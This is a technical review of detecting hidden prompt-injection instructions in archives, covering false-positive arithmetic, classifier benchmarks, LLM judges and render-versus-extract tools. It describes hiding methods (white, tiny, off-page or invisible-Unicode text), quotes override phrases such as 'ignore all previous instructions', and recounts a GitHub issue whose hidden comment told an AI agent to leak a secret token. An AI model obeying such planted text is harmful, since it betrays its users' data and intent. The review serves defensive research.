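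Axelsson then imagined a site with a few dozen workstations that writes a million log records a day. Two attempted intrusions a day each leave traces in ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 belong to an intrusion. If the software detected every intrusion and had a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms would be true. With a more realistic recall of 70%, the share would be 58%. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be true, even if the software detected every intrusion. He concluded that false alarms limit such software more than its ability to recognise intrusions does. In published test results, several detectors had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times higher than the 1 in 100,000 he considered necessary. Detectors that looked for known attack patterns came closer to that rate than those that looked for unusual behaviour.

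He acknowledged that these assumptions were guesses, but his base rate is within a factor of three of the rate for hidden instructions on the web, so the required false-positive rates are also close.

Axelsson also calculated the chance that no intrusion has occurred when there is no alarm, which is close to 1 for any detector. In the billion-page scan with a false-positive rate of 1%, 99.99992% of the unflagged pages are clean. If the detector had flagged nothing, the figure would be 99.9992%. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise that nearly every document its product passes is safe, even if the product detected nothing.

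### Long documents

Axelsson left open how much data a detector should examine before it makes one decision, which he called the unit-of-analysis problem. This matters for stored text because many detectors cannot process a long document at once. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen detectors, which accept between 512 and 2,048 tokens at a time. To search all of a longer document, an operator has to split it, score each piece and flag the document if any piece scores above the threshold.

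Every piece is another chance of a false flag. If the detector wrongly flags a clean piece with probability f, and its errors on different pieces are independent, a clean document of k pieces escapes with probability (1 − f)^k. The false-positive rate for the document is

1 − (1 − f)^k

A contract of 20,000 tokens splits into 40 pieces of up to 512 tokens. If the detector has a false-positive rate of 1% per piece, it flags 33% of clean contracts of this length. At 0.1% per piece, it flags 3.9%. For clean documents of 400 pieces, a rate of 1% per piece means that 98% are flagged. When the per-piece rate is small, the document rate is roughly the per-piece rate times the number of pieces, so limiting false flags to 7 per million clean 40-piece documents would require a per-piece rate below 0.2 per million.

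Errors on neighbouring pieces are seldom independent, though. If one page of a security manual sets off a detector, the next page probably will too. Liu's measurements give an idea of how much this matters, although they concern the outputs of an agent's tools, such as a calendar entry or a payment confirmation, not pieces of a document. He ran detectors on 339 harmless outputs from 97 tasks, about 3.5 per task. ProtectAI v1 flagged 3.5% of the outputs and at least one output in 12.4% of the tasks, almost exactly what the formula gives. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the outputs and at least one in 59.8% of the tasks, where the formula gives 71%. Some of that gap arises because tasks differ in length, and some probably because false flags cluster. The formula is best read as a pessimistic estimate. Clustering also makes reviewers' work easier, because they can dismiss a manual once however many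 of its pieces the detector flagged.

Splitting documents into pieces also makes it easy to combine mismatched figures. A vendor may report a false-positive rate per piece, while the base rate is usually per document. Calculating precision from both gives a result that is much too high for a collection of long reports.

### Which clean documents are present

A detector's false-positive rate depends on the clean text it scans, so precision can change even when the base rate does not. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured this on recorded agent sessions, scored after they had ended. One detector, a simple statistical model (logistic regression) that used the tools an agent had called and general features of its behaviour, had an AUROC of 0.879. At a threshold that caught 77% of the hijacked sessions, it also flagged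 19% of the clean ones. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, its precision would be 0.076, or about 12 false alarms for each true one. If 0.1% were hijacked, its precision would be 0.004.

About a quarter of the clean sessions in that test were hard negatives, meaning they resembled hijacked sessions. The detector flagged 38.7% of these and 11.8% of the ordinary sessions. With the attack rate still at 2%, precision would be 0.117 if all the clean sessions were ordinary and 0.039 if all of them were hard negatives. This threefold difference comes entirely from the choice of clean examples, and many evaluations barely describe the ones they use.

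The effect can be much larger when true cases are rarer. Suppose a detector flags only one ordinary web page in a million, the rate that gave 88% precision in the billion-page scan. Now suppose that one page in 10,000 discusses prompt injection or quotes instructions to a model, and that the detector flags 30% of those. (The one in 10,000 is invented, but the 30% is close to the 31% of harmless prompts on security-related subjects that Shire and Kim's DeBERTa detector flagged.) A billion pages would contain 100,000 such pages, and the detector would flag 30,000 of them. Adding these to the about 1,000 false flags on ordinary pages cuts precision to 19%. Nearly all the false alarms then come from one ten-thousandth of the collection, and a test set of a few thousand random pages might not contain any pages of that kind.

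The false-positive rate can also vary with the format of the text. Liu found that the detector ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of harmless web page excerpts, 1.2% of harmless email excerpts and 30.1% of harmless tool outputs. The odds that a flag is true are inversely proportional to this rate, so they would be about 60 times worse for a store of tool outputs than for web pages if recall and the base rate were the same.

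*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) describes detectors of machine-written text with thresholds that allowed 1% false positives on human-written benchmark text. On web pages from before machine-written text was common, one detector flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. A detector of hidden instructions may also fail to keep its benchmark false-positive rate on a real archive.

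Rarity makes a detector's false-positive rate easy to estimate. Almost every document in a random sample of stored text is clean, so the share that the detector flags is almost the same as its false-positive rate. If an operator runs the detector on a random sample of 100,000 documents and it flags 1,000, the operator can estimate a false-positive rate of about 1% without labeling any documents. This stops working once the flagged share is close to the base rate, because some of the flags may then be true positives, but by that point there are few enough flagged documents to read.

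Confirming the very low false-positive rates that a web scan needs takes a much larger sample. If a detector flags none of *n* clean documents, its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Showing that a detector raises fewer than 7 false flags per million therefore takes more than 400,000 clean documents with no flags. One of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested raised no false alarms on 825 clean sessions, but they calculate that its true rate could still be as high as 0.4%. At 8 true cases per million, a detector with that rate and the same recall would have a precision of about 0.15%.

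### Why ROC curves hide the problem

Adding a billion clean pages of the same kind to a test set makes precision collapse but leaves the ROC curve unchanged, because recall and the false-positive rate are each calculated from only one class of document. The useful part of the curve is also hard to see. On a plot ten centimetres wide, every threshold at which half the flags from a web scan would be true lies within the leftmost thousandth of a millimetre. Axelsson had to cut off the horizontal axes of his plots, one at 5% and the other at 0.01%, to make the useful region visible.

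Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that people misread specificity, the share of clean items that a detector leaves alone. Even a detector with 99% specificity would wrongly flag ten million pages out of a billion. They recommend a precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. The base rate directly affects this curve. A detector that guesses at random has a precision equal to the base rate, which is 0.0008% on the web. The detector at the start of this section would have a precision of 0.07% at 90% recall, which is barely above the bottom of the plot.

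That holds only if the curve uses the right base rate. Shire and Kim's DeBERTa detector has an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) of 0.9985, where 1 is perfect, on a test set in which 53% of the prompts are attacks. The same detector's precision falls to 7% when 0.1% of the prompts are attacks. Such test sets are normal. In the eleven evaluations of agent-monitoring detectors that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test sets that mixed both classes, and none of the evaluations varied the share. The remedy is to recalculate precision at every threshold with the base rate that the operator expects. When Abbasi and colleagues did this for their logistic regression, its AUPRC was 0.523 at a 10% attack rate, 0.232 at 2% and 0.156 at 1%, while its AUROC stayed at 0.879.

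McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, object to the common advice that AUPRC is the better measure whenever one class is rare. When documents are ranked from highest score to lowest, swapping a clean document with a true case just below it corrects one mistake. They prove that this swap raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises AUPRC more near the top. The choice between the two measures should therefore depend on which mistakes matter to the user, not on rarity alone.

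McDermott and colleagues also show that AUPRC can favour groups in which true cases are common. If hidden instructions are more common in agent-forum posts than in emails, a company that scans both together and chooses its detector by AUPRC could end up with one that is better on the posts but no better on the emails. The advice to prefer AUPRC when classes are imbalanced is also poorly supported. McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers that repeat it, 167 of them without a citation. The source that the others cite most often argues that the precision-recall curve can be more informative when classes are imbalanced, not that the area under it is the better score.

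They object to using the area as a general-purpose score, but the case for looking at the curve still stands. Their guidance also favours AUPRC for a scan with few reviewers, since they recommend it for searches in which false positives are a serious problem and people examine only the highest-ranked items. For cancer screening, where a miss is the worst outcome, they prefer AUROC, because a clinic will use a low threshold. An investigator who wants every copy of a hidden instruction may be in the clinic's position if the document store is small. On a billion pages, a low threshold would flag more documents than reviewers could read, so improvements far down the ranking would not help them find more copies. An operator who knows how many flags the reviewers can read needs only the number of true cases among that many top-ranked documents, and can ignore both areas.

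### What a scan with low precision is worth

A scan with a precision of 0.7% can still be worth running because it reduces how much a reviewer has to read. A reviewer who reads web pages at random finds one hidden instruction in 125,000 pages. A reviewer who reads only the pages flagged by a detector with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1% finds one in 140, which is about 900 times less reading per find. Even the detector with a false-positive rate of 1% cuts the reading by a factor of 90.

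Whether that is enough depends on the number of flags, which, unlike precision, grows with the collection. Suppose a firm has two million documents, 20 of which contain a hidden instruction. The detector with the 0.1% false-positive rate finds 18 of them and wrongly flags about 2,000 clean documents, so its precision is 0.9%. At 30 seconds per document, one reviewer can read everything flagged in 17 hours, while reading the whole collection would take about nine years of full-time work. On a billion web pages, the same detector produces a million flags, which would take one person more than four years to read. The web scan therefore needs a lower false-positive rate or a further test before anybody starts reading. A slow, careful test would work far better on the flagged pages, where the odds of a hidden instruction are 1 to 139, than on all the pages, where they are 1 to 125,000.

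Simple methods can achieve very low false-positive rates. The phrase search by Khodayari and colleagues produced about 9 false matches per million pages, close to the rate at which half of all flags are true. They confirmed 48% of the matched pages, though that includes the headers they accepted unread. It is unknown how much recall the search lost to achieve this low rate.

Low precision does damage when an organisation acts on flags without reading them. With a false-positive rate of 1%, automatic deletion would remove ten million clean pages along with 7,200 bad ones, and the losses would fall most heavily on material such as security research. It may be acceptable to leave 1% of pages out of an agent's index, but not to delete 1% of a company's mail. The raw number of flags is also unusable as a measure of prevalence, since in this example it would overstate the number of hidden instructions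 by a factor of 1,250.

Reviewers also get used to false alarms. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships. He concluded from them that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half its warnings are false. This is less dangerous in a retrospective scan, because a flagged document can wait a day and a second person can check it. But a reviewer who has just dismissed a thousand harmless pages may well dismiss the next one even if it contains hidden instructions.

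## How well text classifiers separate injections from ordinary text

A one-pass scan of the web can raise only about 7 false flags per million clean pages if half its flags are to be correct. Trained classifiers raise far more. Liu tested fifteen on ordinary prose, and even the one with the fewest false alarms flagged about 1,000 per million short passages. In separate tests with planted instructions, the same classifier missed between 31% and 90% of the instructions at a threshold that allowed 1% false positives.

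### Three kinds of detector

The simplest trained detectors add up word weights. They count the words and pairs of neighbouring words in a document and scale up the counts of those that few documents contain, which is called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). Training gives each word or pair a weight, which is positive if it is more typical of attacks than of clean text. The detector multiplies the scaled counts by the weights, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. In Shire and Kim's version, words with large weights included "tool", "internal", "disregard" and "system". Their detector gave a score of 0.72 to a harmless question about why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" would be risky in a legal research tool. A word-weight model covers a whole document, but one line of instructions in a long report barely changes the total.

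An encoder is a language model that represents a text as numbers instead of continuing it. Developers fine-tune a general-purpose encoder, such as DeBERTa, by training it further on labelled examples. The encoder represents each token in the context of its neighbours, so in principle it can distinguish an order from a quoted order. Most of Liu's fifteen detectors are small classifiers of this type, with 68 million to 596 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

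For inputs longer than a detector could take at once, Liu followed each developer's documentation, cutting the text off for eleven of the fifteen detectors and splitting it into pieces for the other four. A detector that cuts its input at 512 tokens will miss an instruction on page three of a contract. Splitting avoids this but causes more false flags. The detector in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) still ranked 2,000-word documents almost as well as short emails, with an AUROC of 0.998, so an operator who splits documents can reduce the false flags by raising the threshold as the number of pieces grows.

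The third option is to ask a large general-purpose model to judge the passage. Liu prompted the model to answer "Yes" if the text tried to make an assistant do something its user had not asked for, and "No" if it only described a procedure or contained ordinary requests between people. He scored each text by the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" as the first word of the answer. He cut each text at 6,000 characters, roughly 1,000 words, although many models accept far more. He also gave the model the user's request, which a retrospective scan does not have.

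The table shows roughly how much computing a page of 1,000 tokens needs. The estimates assume two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token and a graphics processor (GPU) that sustains 100 trillion operations a second.

| Kind | Time per page | Time for a billion pages | How much of a long document it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word weights | About 1 millisecond on one processor core | 12 days on one core | All of it, but with little word order |
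| Encoder, 184 million parameters | 4 milliseconds on a GPU | 6 weeks on one GPU | 512 to 2,048 tokens at a time |
| Large model, 8 billion parameters | 160 milliseconds on a GPU | 5 years on one GPU | As much as the operator will pay for |

A hundred GPUs could finish the slowest of these jobs in under three weeks. For an organisation with that much hardware, false alarms are a bigger constraint than computing time.

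### Fifteen detectors on the same text

Liu ran the detectors on 7,504 clean passages of ordinary prose of 80 to 220 words, about 2,500 each from software README files, business emails and educational web pages. At default thresholds, the share flagged ranged from 0.1% to 99.9%, depending on the detector. The 0.1% figure is a rough estimate because it represents only about eight passages. Liu had already excluded two other detectors that flagged every README passage he gave them. One of these also flagged two of five plain sentences such as "The weather is nice today."

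To measure recall, Liu used two simulated agent environments. AgentDojo gives an agent tools for email, banking, travel and workplace chat, and τ-bench puts it in customer service for a shop and an airline. Both include the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran these calls without a model and recorded what the tools returned. He then planted instructions in the data, ran the same calls again and labelled every changed output as injected. His third test, BIPIA, inserts attacks into emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

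He had first tried to label outputs by searching for the exact text of the attack. But AgentDojo rewraps long lines when it saves them, so the search labeled every output containing one of the attacks as clean. An exact-phrase search of stored text can fail in the same way unless it ignores line breaks.

The table shows nine of the detectors and one of the judges. The recall figures use thresholds that allowed 1% false positives on the clean half of each test.

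| Detector | Ordinary prose flagged | Recall, AgentDojo | Recall, τ-bench | Recall, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 0.3% | 0.7% | 23.3% | 0.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
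| Sheltron | 12.0% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prismor | 57.7% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| JasperLS | 99.9% | 23.4% | 18.7% | 4.9% |
| Judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | Not measured | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |

A low false-positive rate alone doesn't make a classifier useful. ProtectAI v1 flags little ordinary prose, but at a 1% false-positive rate it detects almost none of the attacks in AgentDojo or BIPIA.

A detector's recall on one test is a poor guide to its recall on another. PIGuard has the highest recall of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA but ranks thirteenth on AgentDojo. Liu compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between the two agent environments, and neither figure was statistically significant. False-positive rates were more consistent, with a tau of 0.67 between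 the agent environments, but a detector's rate on ordinary prose did not predict its rate on tool outputs. Operators therefore need to measure false positives on the collection they plan to scan.

### Training text and where a detector works

Liu attributes these results to the form of each detector's training text. PIGuard's public training data contains 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, some with attacks and some without. None of the attack strings in Liu's BIPIA test appear in those inputs, but the test attacks came from the same generator as those in the training data and appeared in the same kinds of emails and tables.

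PIGuard's training data also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short standalone prompts. In τ-bench they appeared inside product names in a shop's database. PIGuard detected 52.1% of the outputs containing an instruction from its training data and 55.8% of those containing a new one, so training on the wording did not help when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. Horizon-Labs did best in both agent environments. Liu searched the five most relevant sources of Horizon-Labs's training data and found no attacks from his tests, but those sources did contain instructions planted in documents and tool responses.

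The τ-bench comparison is good evidence that memorising attack strings is not enough, although only nine of the instructions were new to PIGuard. The evidence for the broader claim about form comes mostly from two detectors, because the other developers published too little about their training data for Liu to check.

Detection rates also depend on the purpose of the attack. BIPIA includes instructions to do an unrelated, harmless task. At 1% false positives, PIGuard caught 93% of these and Prompt Guard 1 caught 39%, while no other detector or judge caught more than 20%. Most of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web also ask for irrelevant output. These are probably easier to detect because they contain explicit overrides, but nobody has run these detectors on them.

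File format can change the results even when the words stay the same. Removing HTML tables, badges and links from clean README files cut PIGuard's false-positive rate on them from 24.6% to 5.6%. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested the same web pages as HTML, as Markdown (a plain-text format with light markup) and as the outline that browsers provide for screen readers. Every version contained the full injection, but recall fell by 14 to 16 percentage points on the Markdown version. A detector's HTML scores may therefore overstate how well it will work on an archive that stores web pages as Markdown.

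### Large models as judges

A judge needs no training data, but its results depend on how it is prompted. Liu asked the Qwen judge about actions, and it caught only 1% of the BIPIA attacks meant to change how the assistant answers the user's question, for example by reversing the text.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B with four versions of a judging prompt, each on 10,054 texts. A plain question caught 11% of indirect injections and flagged 1.4% of clean texts. Adding three worked examples raised these figures to 46% and 3.5%. Telling the model that it was a security analyst raised them to 93% and 18.9%, and with this prompt it flagged 91% of BIPIA's clean emails. A fifth version asked the model to reason before answering, but it ran out of space before reaching a verdict. The model answered only yes or no, so an operator could not adjust a threshold to get a result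 between these.

Both studies used small models from 2024. *BrowseSafe++* tested current models on web pages. Opus 5.5 had the lowest false-positive rate of the frontier models, at 3.8% to 4.8% depending on the format, and its F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was between 84% and 87%. A fine-tuned detector with 0.8 billion parameters, about a tenth of the size of Fomin's judge, had an F1 of 93% to 98% and flagged 1.4% to 7.4% of clean pages. The clean pages in such a test may contain more text that resembles injections than the web does. Even so, a rate of 3.8% means 38,000 false flags per million clean pages, so a larger, more capable model does not by itself solve the problem.

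### Clean text that resembles an attack

NotInject is a set of 339 harmless prompts built around words that are common in attacks, such as "ignore". *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) tested LLM Guard, an open-source toolkit that uses the ProtectAI v2 detector, on these prompts mixed with an equal number of real attacks. LLM Guard caught none of the attacks at a 1% false positive rate and 0.3% of them at a 5% rate. On a test set without harmless prompts written to resemble attacks, it caught 33% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate.

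A language model wrote NotInject's prompts around a list of trigger words. Shire and Kim wanted harmless text that people had written for their own reasons, so they collected 872 prompts about security, system prompts and similar subjects from three public collections of conversations and instructions. They also wrote 600 prompts themselves. Their DeBERTa detector had an F1 of 0.988 on held-out data from the sources it had trained on, but it flagged 31% of the collected prompts and 48% of the ones they had written.

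A stricter threshold did not solve this. Shire and Kim tried every threshold for three detectors, training the DeBERTa and DistilBERT models five times each from different random starting points. No threshold achieved an F1 of at least 0.95 while flagging no more than 10% of the collected prompts. With F1 at 0.95 or higher, the lowest average false-positive rates were 23% for DeBERTa, 24% for the word-weight model and 28% for DistilBERT. In one DeBERTa run, 63% of the harmless prompts scored 0.1 or less, but 32% scored 0.9 or more. Many harmless prompts scored as high as real attacks, so any threshold that left them unflagged would also have missed attacks.

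Shire and Kim then added 419 hard negatives, which were harmless prompts written in security language, to the training data. DeBERTa's false-positive rate fell from 48% to 0.1% on the 600 prompts they had written, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the collected prompts. DistilBERT's rate on the collected prompts fell from 46% to 39%, which could have been chance. Varying the number of hard negatives between 100 and 419 made no clear difference. The added examples resembled the prompts Shire and Kim had written, and the improvement did not extend to text from elsewhere. They did not test hard negatives from the same sources as the collected prompts, which might have worked.

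Some of these false alarms come from the prompt's grammar as well as its subject. DeBERTa flagged 59% of the collected prompts that contained an explicit instruction, such as "act as a…", and 25% of the others. Instructions are more common in chatbot prompts than in archived documents, so these rates are probably higher than they would be for most stored text. Ordinary professional language can also cause false alarms. The word-weight model flagged 25% of clean legal texts from the European Court of Human Rights but no clean medical texts.

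*The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026) reports a test closer to what an archive contains, using 2,386 clean white papers, accounts of hacking competitions and other security documents. A word-weight detector flagged 51.9% of them, or 12.3% at a stricter threshold. The smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged 21.3%, compared with 0.3% of Liu's ordinary prose. If one page in 10,000 were a security document like these, a 21.3% rate on those pages alone would produce three times as many false flags as a web scan can tolerate.

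Shire and Kim also tested 405 attacks disguised with digits in place of letters, lookalike characters from other alphabets, or invisible characters. DeBERTa caught 98.7% of them and the word-weight model 96.5%. Both had trained on the same kinds of disguise, so the result does not show how well they would catch attacks disguised in a new way. Prompt Guard 2, which had not trained on this data, caught 32%, slightly below the 37% it caught in the main test set.

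### Collections the detector has never seen

The usual way to test a classifier is to divide each dataset into a part for training and a part for testing. Fomin shows that this can overstate how well detectors of malicious prompts work on new datasets. He combined 18 datasets, with 105,000 examples of injections, other attacks and clean text, and trained a probe on them. A probe is a small classifier that works on a language model's internal activations, here those of Llama 3.1 8B. With the usual test, its AUROC was 0.996. When Fomin instead left one dataset out of training at a time and tested the probe on that dataset, the AUROC fell to 0.912.

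The Enron emails are a public collection of real business mail. The probe flagged 0.8% of them when other Enron emails were in its training data, and 17.4% when none were. A company scanning its own mailboxes with a ready-made detector is in the second situation, because the detector wasn't trained on that company's mail.

Eleven of Fomin's datasets were either entirely malicious or entirely clean, so the probe could label their texts correctly just by recognising the dataset. It could have learned, for example, that anything resembling an Enron email is clean. A classifier trained to identify the source of a text was right 96.6% of the time. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and the best improved accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. He does not claim that these shortcuts cause the whole gap, because disabling the ones he identified made almost no difference.

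One response is to train on documents from the collection itself. The operator can label a random sample as clean with very few errors. But if the clean examples are company mail and the attacks come from elsewhere, the detector may learn to treat all company mail as clean and miss the attacks in it. Planting instructions in some of the sampled emails would prevent this, and would also fit Liu's finding about the form of the training text. None of these studies tested the method on a real archive.

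### Recall at strict thresholds

In January 2025, Jacob and colleagues called for extremely low false-positive rates. They tested detectors at four such rates, using thousands of chat messages and tasks, some with planted attacks. The table shows recall for two versions of their detector, PromptShield, and for Meta's original Prompt Guard.

| False-positive rate | PromptShield, 8 billion parameters | PromptShield, 184 million parameters | Prompt Guard |
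|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.8% | 43.2% | 12.8% |
| 0.5% | 87.8% | 40.5% | 12.4% |
| 0.1% | 65.3% | 31.5% | 9.4% |
| 0.05% | 47.5% | No usable threshold | 1.5% |

The large version of PromptShield has an AUROC of 0.998, but it misses more than half of attacks at the strictest setting, a false positive rate of 0.05%. More training data helped only up to a point. Recall at that setting was slightly higher with 5,000 training examples (50.7%) than with 20,000.

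At a false positive rate of 0.05%, PromptShield would flag about 3,800 of the 8,000 real injections in a billion web pages, along with 500,000 clean pages, or about 130 false positives for each true one. This assumes the benchmark results hold for web pages, which is doubtful. Jacob and colleagues chose their thresholds on the test data, and later said they should have used separate data. The test had about 24,000 examples, so the 0.05% threshold depends on at most a dozen false positives.

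Most other studies report no false-positive rate below 1%, which is more than 1,000 times the highest rate workable for a one-pass web scan. Some measure even that rate poorly. *PVDetector* (2026) set its thresholds on 100 clean queries, and a detector that flags one query in 100 could easily have a true false-positive rate of nearly 5%. One of the test sets that Akinrele and Gowda used had only 40 clean prompts, so a false-positive rate of 1% there meant no false alarms.

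The best detector can also depend on the measure. In the NotInject test, the word-weight model had the highest F1 averaged over the two classes, at 0.81 against 0.73 for DeBERTa. But DeBERTa would be the better choice for a large scan, where false positives must be rare, because at a 1% false positive rate it caught 35% of the attacks and the word-weight model caught 23%.

No one appears to have published a test of a trained detector at a false-positive rate of one in 10,000 or lower on natural documents. The closest tests are too small to show a rate that low. For example, Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the 1,533 clean τ-bench outputs, but its true false-positive rate on such outputs could still be as high as 0.2%. The phrase search by Khodayari and colleagues did reach a rate that low, but it is not a trained classifier.

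These detectors may still be good enough for a smaller collection. At the firm with two million documents, Prompt Guard 2 would flag up to 10,000 clean documents if each document had about five passages and the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of passages, as it did on Liu's prose. One reviewer could check those in about 83 hours. Checking everything flagged by any of several detectors would take longer. *WAInjectBench* (2025) reports that the false-positive rate of such a combination was nearly the sum of the individual rates, because the detectors tended to flag different clean texts.

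The missing test would need little compute, since an encoder could score a million archived pages in about an hour on one GPU. The operator could set the threshold to flag 100 of them, or one in 10,000, and read those 100 to count the false alarms. The operator could then plant known instructions in other pages from the same archive and score those pages to measure recall at that threshold, at least for the kinds of instruction planted.

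## Comparing what a person sees with what a machine reads

The classifiers in the previous section judge a document by its words alone, but a stored file often also shows whether a person who opened it would see those words. Issue 28575 in the public repository of Google's Gemini command-line tool looks like a bug report about API keys that contain special characters. Its stored text also includes a comment that GitHub never displays, which contains instructions for the project's own AI agent to copy a secret access token to a place where later steps could leak it. The hidden comment is suspicious because a bug report has no obvious reason to include text that only a machine can read. Nakibly and Babo (2026) found the issue in a census of hidden text on GitHub, *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*

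A detector that receives only extracted text cannot use this evidence. Suppose a security article prints a paragraph quoting an attack, and a job applicant pastes the same paragraph into a résumé in white letters on a white background. Extraction software returns the same words for both. The surrounding text may help, but a detector that examines one passage at a time has to give both the same score, so any threshold that catches the résumé also flags the article. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) makes this argument and is itself an example, since it prints many real attack prompts and hides none.

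### How text can be in a file but not on the page

Text can match the colour of its background, be fully transparent, or be so small that it looks like a speck or a thin line. It can also sit beyond the edge of the page or underneath a picture. Many formats let an author mark content as not displayed, and a PDF can have layers that are switched off. A font is a table that pairs character codes with shapes, so a doctored font can display a blank space where software reads a letter. Unicode, the standard list of characters, includes some that have no visible shape. Some fields never appear on a page, such as comments, metadata and the image descriptions that screen readers speak aloud.

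Office files have more places than most formats where the text a person sees can differ from the text a program reads. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, put unique marker strings in different parts of Word, Excel and PowerPoint files and ran ten common extraction programs on them. In 19 kinds of location, at least one program returned text that a person would not see in the normal view, including speaker notes, hidden slides and hidden spreadsheet rows. In 12 others, at least one program dropped text that a person would see, such as footers and footnotes.

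What the machine reads depends on the software that extracts the text. Murray found that pdftotext, a widely used extraction tool, ignores text in a switched-off PDF layer, while ChatGPT read it. A scan will miss some of the text the agent reads if its extractor skips more than the agent's does, so it is safer to extract everything the file contains.

### Rendering a passage and reading it back

Murray's tool, PhantomLint, checks PDFs and web pages for hidden prompts without needing to know how the author hid them. It first switches on all layers in a PDF and enlarges the page area, so that text beyond the edge is included. It then works in four steps:

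1. It divides the document into blocks of text and uses a small language model to compare each stretch of words with ten stock phrases, such as "give a positive review" and "this candidate is well qualified". Blocks without a close match go no further.
2. It finds the smallest rectangle that a suspicious block occupies and renders that part of the page as an image.
3. It runs optical character recognition (OCR), which turns pictures of text back into text, on the image.
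4. It lists the words in the block that OCR did not find. If they overlap with the suspicious wording, it reports a hidden prompt.

The rectangle has to be small because a page may contain both a visible prompt and a hidden one. If the tool compared whole pages, it could match the hidden prompt's words to the same words in the visible prompt and fail to flag it. OCR can also pick up text that a person wouldn't see. The program Murray used could read almost-white letters on a white background, so PhantomLint blurs low-contrast areas before running OCR.

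Murray tested PhantomLint on 3,402 documents. He made 26 of them to cover the different hiding methods, and the tool found the prompt in every one. Another 119 were real documents containing prompts, mostly résumés and research preprints. The tool found all 113 hidden prompts and flagged none of the six documents in which the prompt was visible. The remaining 3,257 were papers accepted by the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). PhantomLint flagged three, all false alarms. In two, OCR had misread letters from other alphabets, and the third contained deliberately tiny print.

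The published false-positive rate is about 0.092%, or three in 3,257. Because there were only three false alarms, the exact 95% confidence interval is wide, running from 0.019% to 0.27%, or 190 to 2,700 false flags per million papers. Even the lower figure is far above 7 per million, the rate at which half the flags from a web scan would be true. But if one document in 1,000 had a hidden instruction, and a detector had perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 0.092%, about half of its flags would be correct.

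The perfect recall is limited evidence of how well the tool finds hidden instructions. Apart from 17 known preprints, Murray found the real documents by searching Google for phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions", which is also on the tool's own list. A hidden instruction in unfamiliar words might not pass the first step, and the tool would then never render it.

PhantomLint's result on the ICML papers is similarly uncertain. Murray chose these papers because ICML's *Publication Ethics* page states that the organisers found "a handful of cases" of hidden prompts among the accepted papers, but PhantomLint found none. Authors may have removed the prompts before the final versions went online, or the tool may have missed them, but Murray does not discuss which.

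Only the six documents with visible prompts directly test whether the tool can tell a visible prompt from a hidden one. A perfect result on six documents is compatible with an error rate as high as 46%. Some of the ICML papers probably quote attack prompts too, which would be further evidence in the tool's favour, but Murray did not count them.

### Hidden prompts in academic manuscripts

*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2026) identified 18 manuscripts on the preprint server arXiv that contained instructions to AI reviewers in white or microscopic text. Ten asked for a positive review, three for a recommendation to accept the paper, and two for both. The other three outlined a whole review, including which minor weaknesses to mention. Lin searched for known phrases in July 2025 and presents the count as a lower bound, not a rate. Authors could also hide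 a prompt during review and delete it before publication.

Some people defended these prompts as traps for reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin rejects this defence because a trap does not need to praise the paper. Murray did find one prompt that fits the defence, which instructs AI reviewers to include the phrase "methodically considered" and otherwise leave the review unchanged. ICML also distinguishes between the two uses, treating hidden prompts meant to obtain a favourable review as misconduct and those meant to detect AI use as acceptable. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) reports that another conference, ICLR, now also classes hidden instructions to language models as research misconduct.

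*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the ICML organisers added an invisible instruction to the PDF of every submission in 2026, telling a language model to include two phrases picked at random from a list of 170,000. They caught 795 AI-assisted reviews by people who had agreed not to use AI. A scan of the reviewers' copies would have flagged all of the roughly 25,000 submissions, and each flag would have been correct under the functional rule, although the submitting authors had hidden nothing. NeurIPS, another large conference, did something similar. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that a NeurIPS reviewer initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the text. Comparing the two views can prove that a file contains a concealed instruction,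 but not who put it there.

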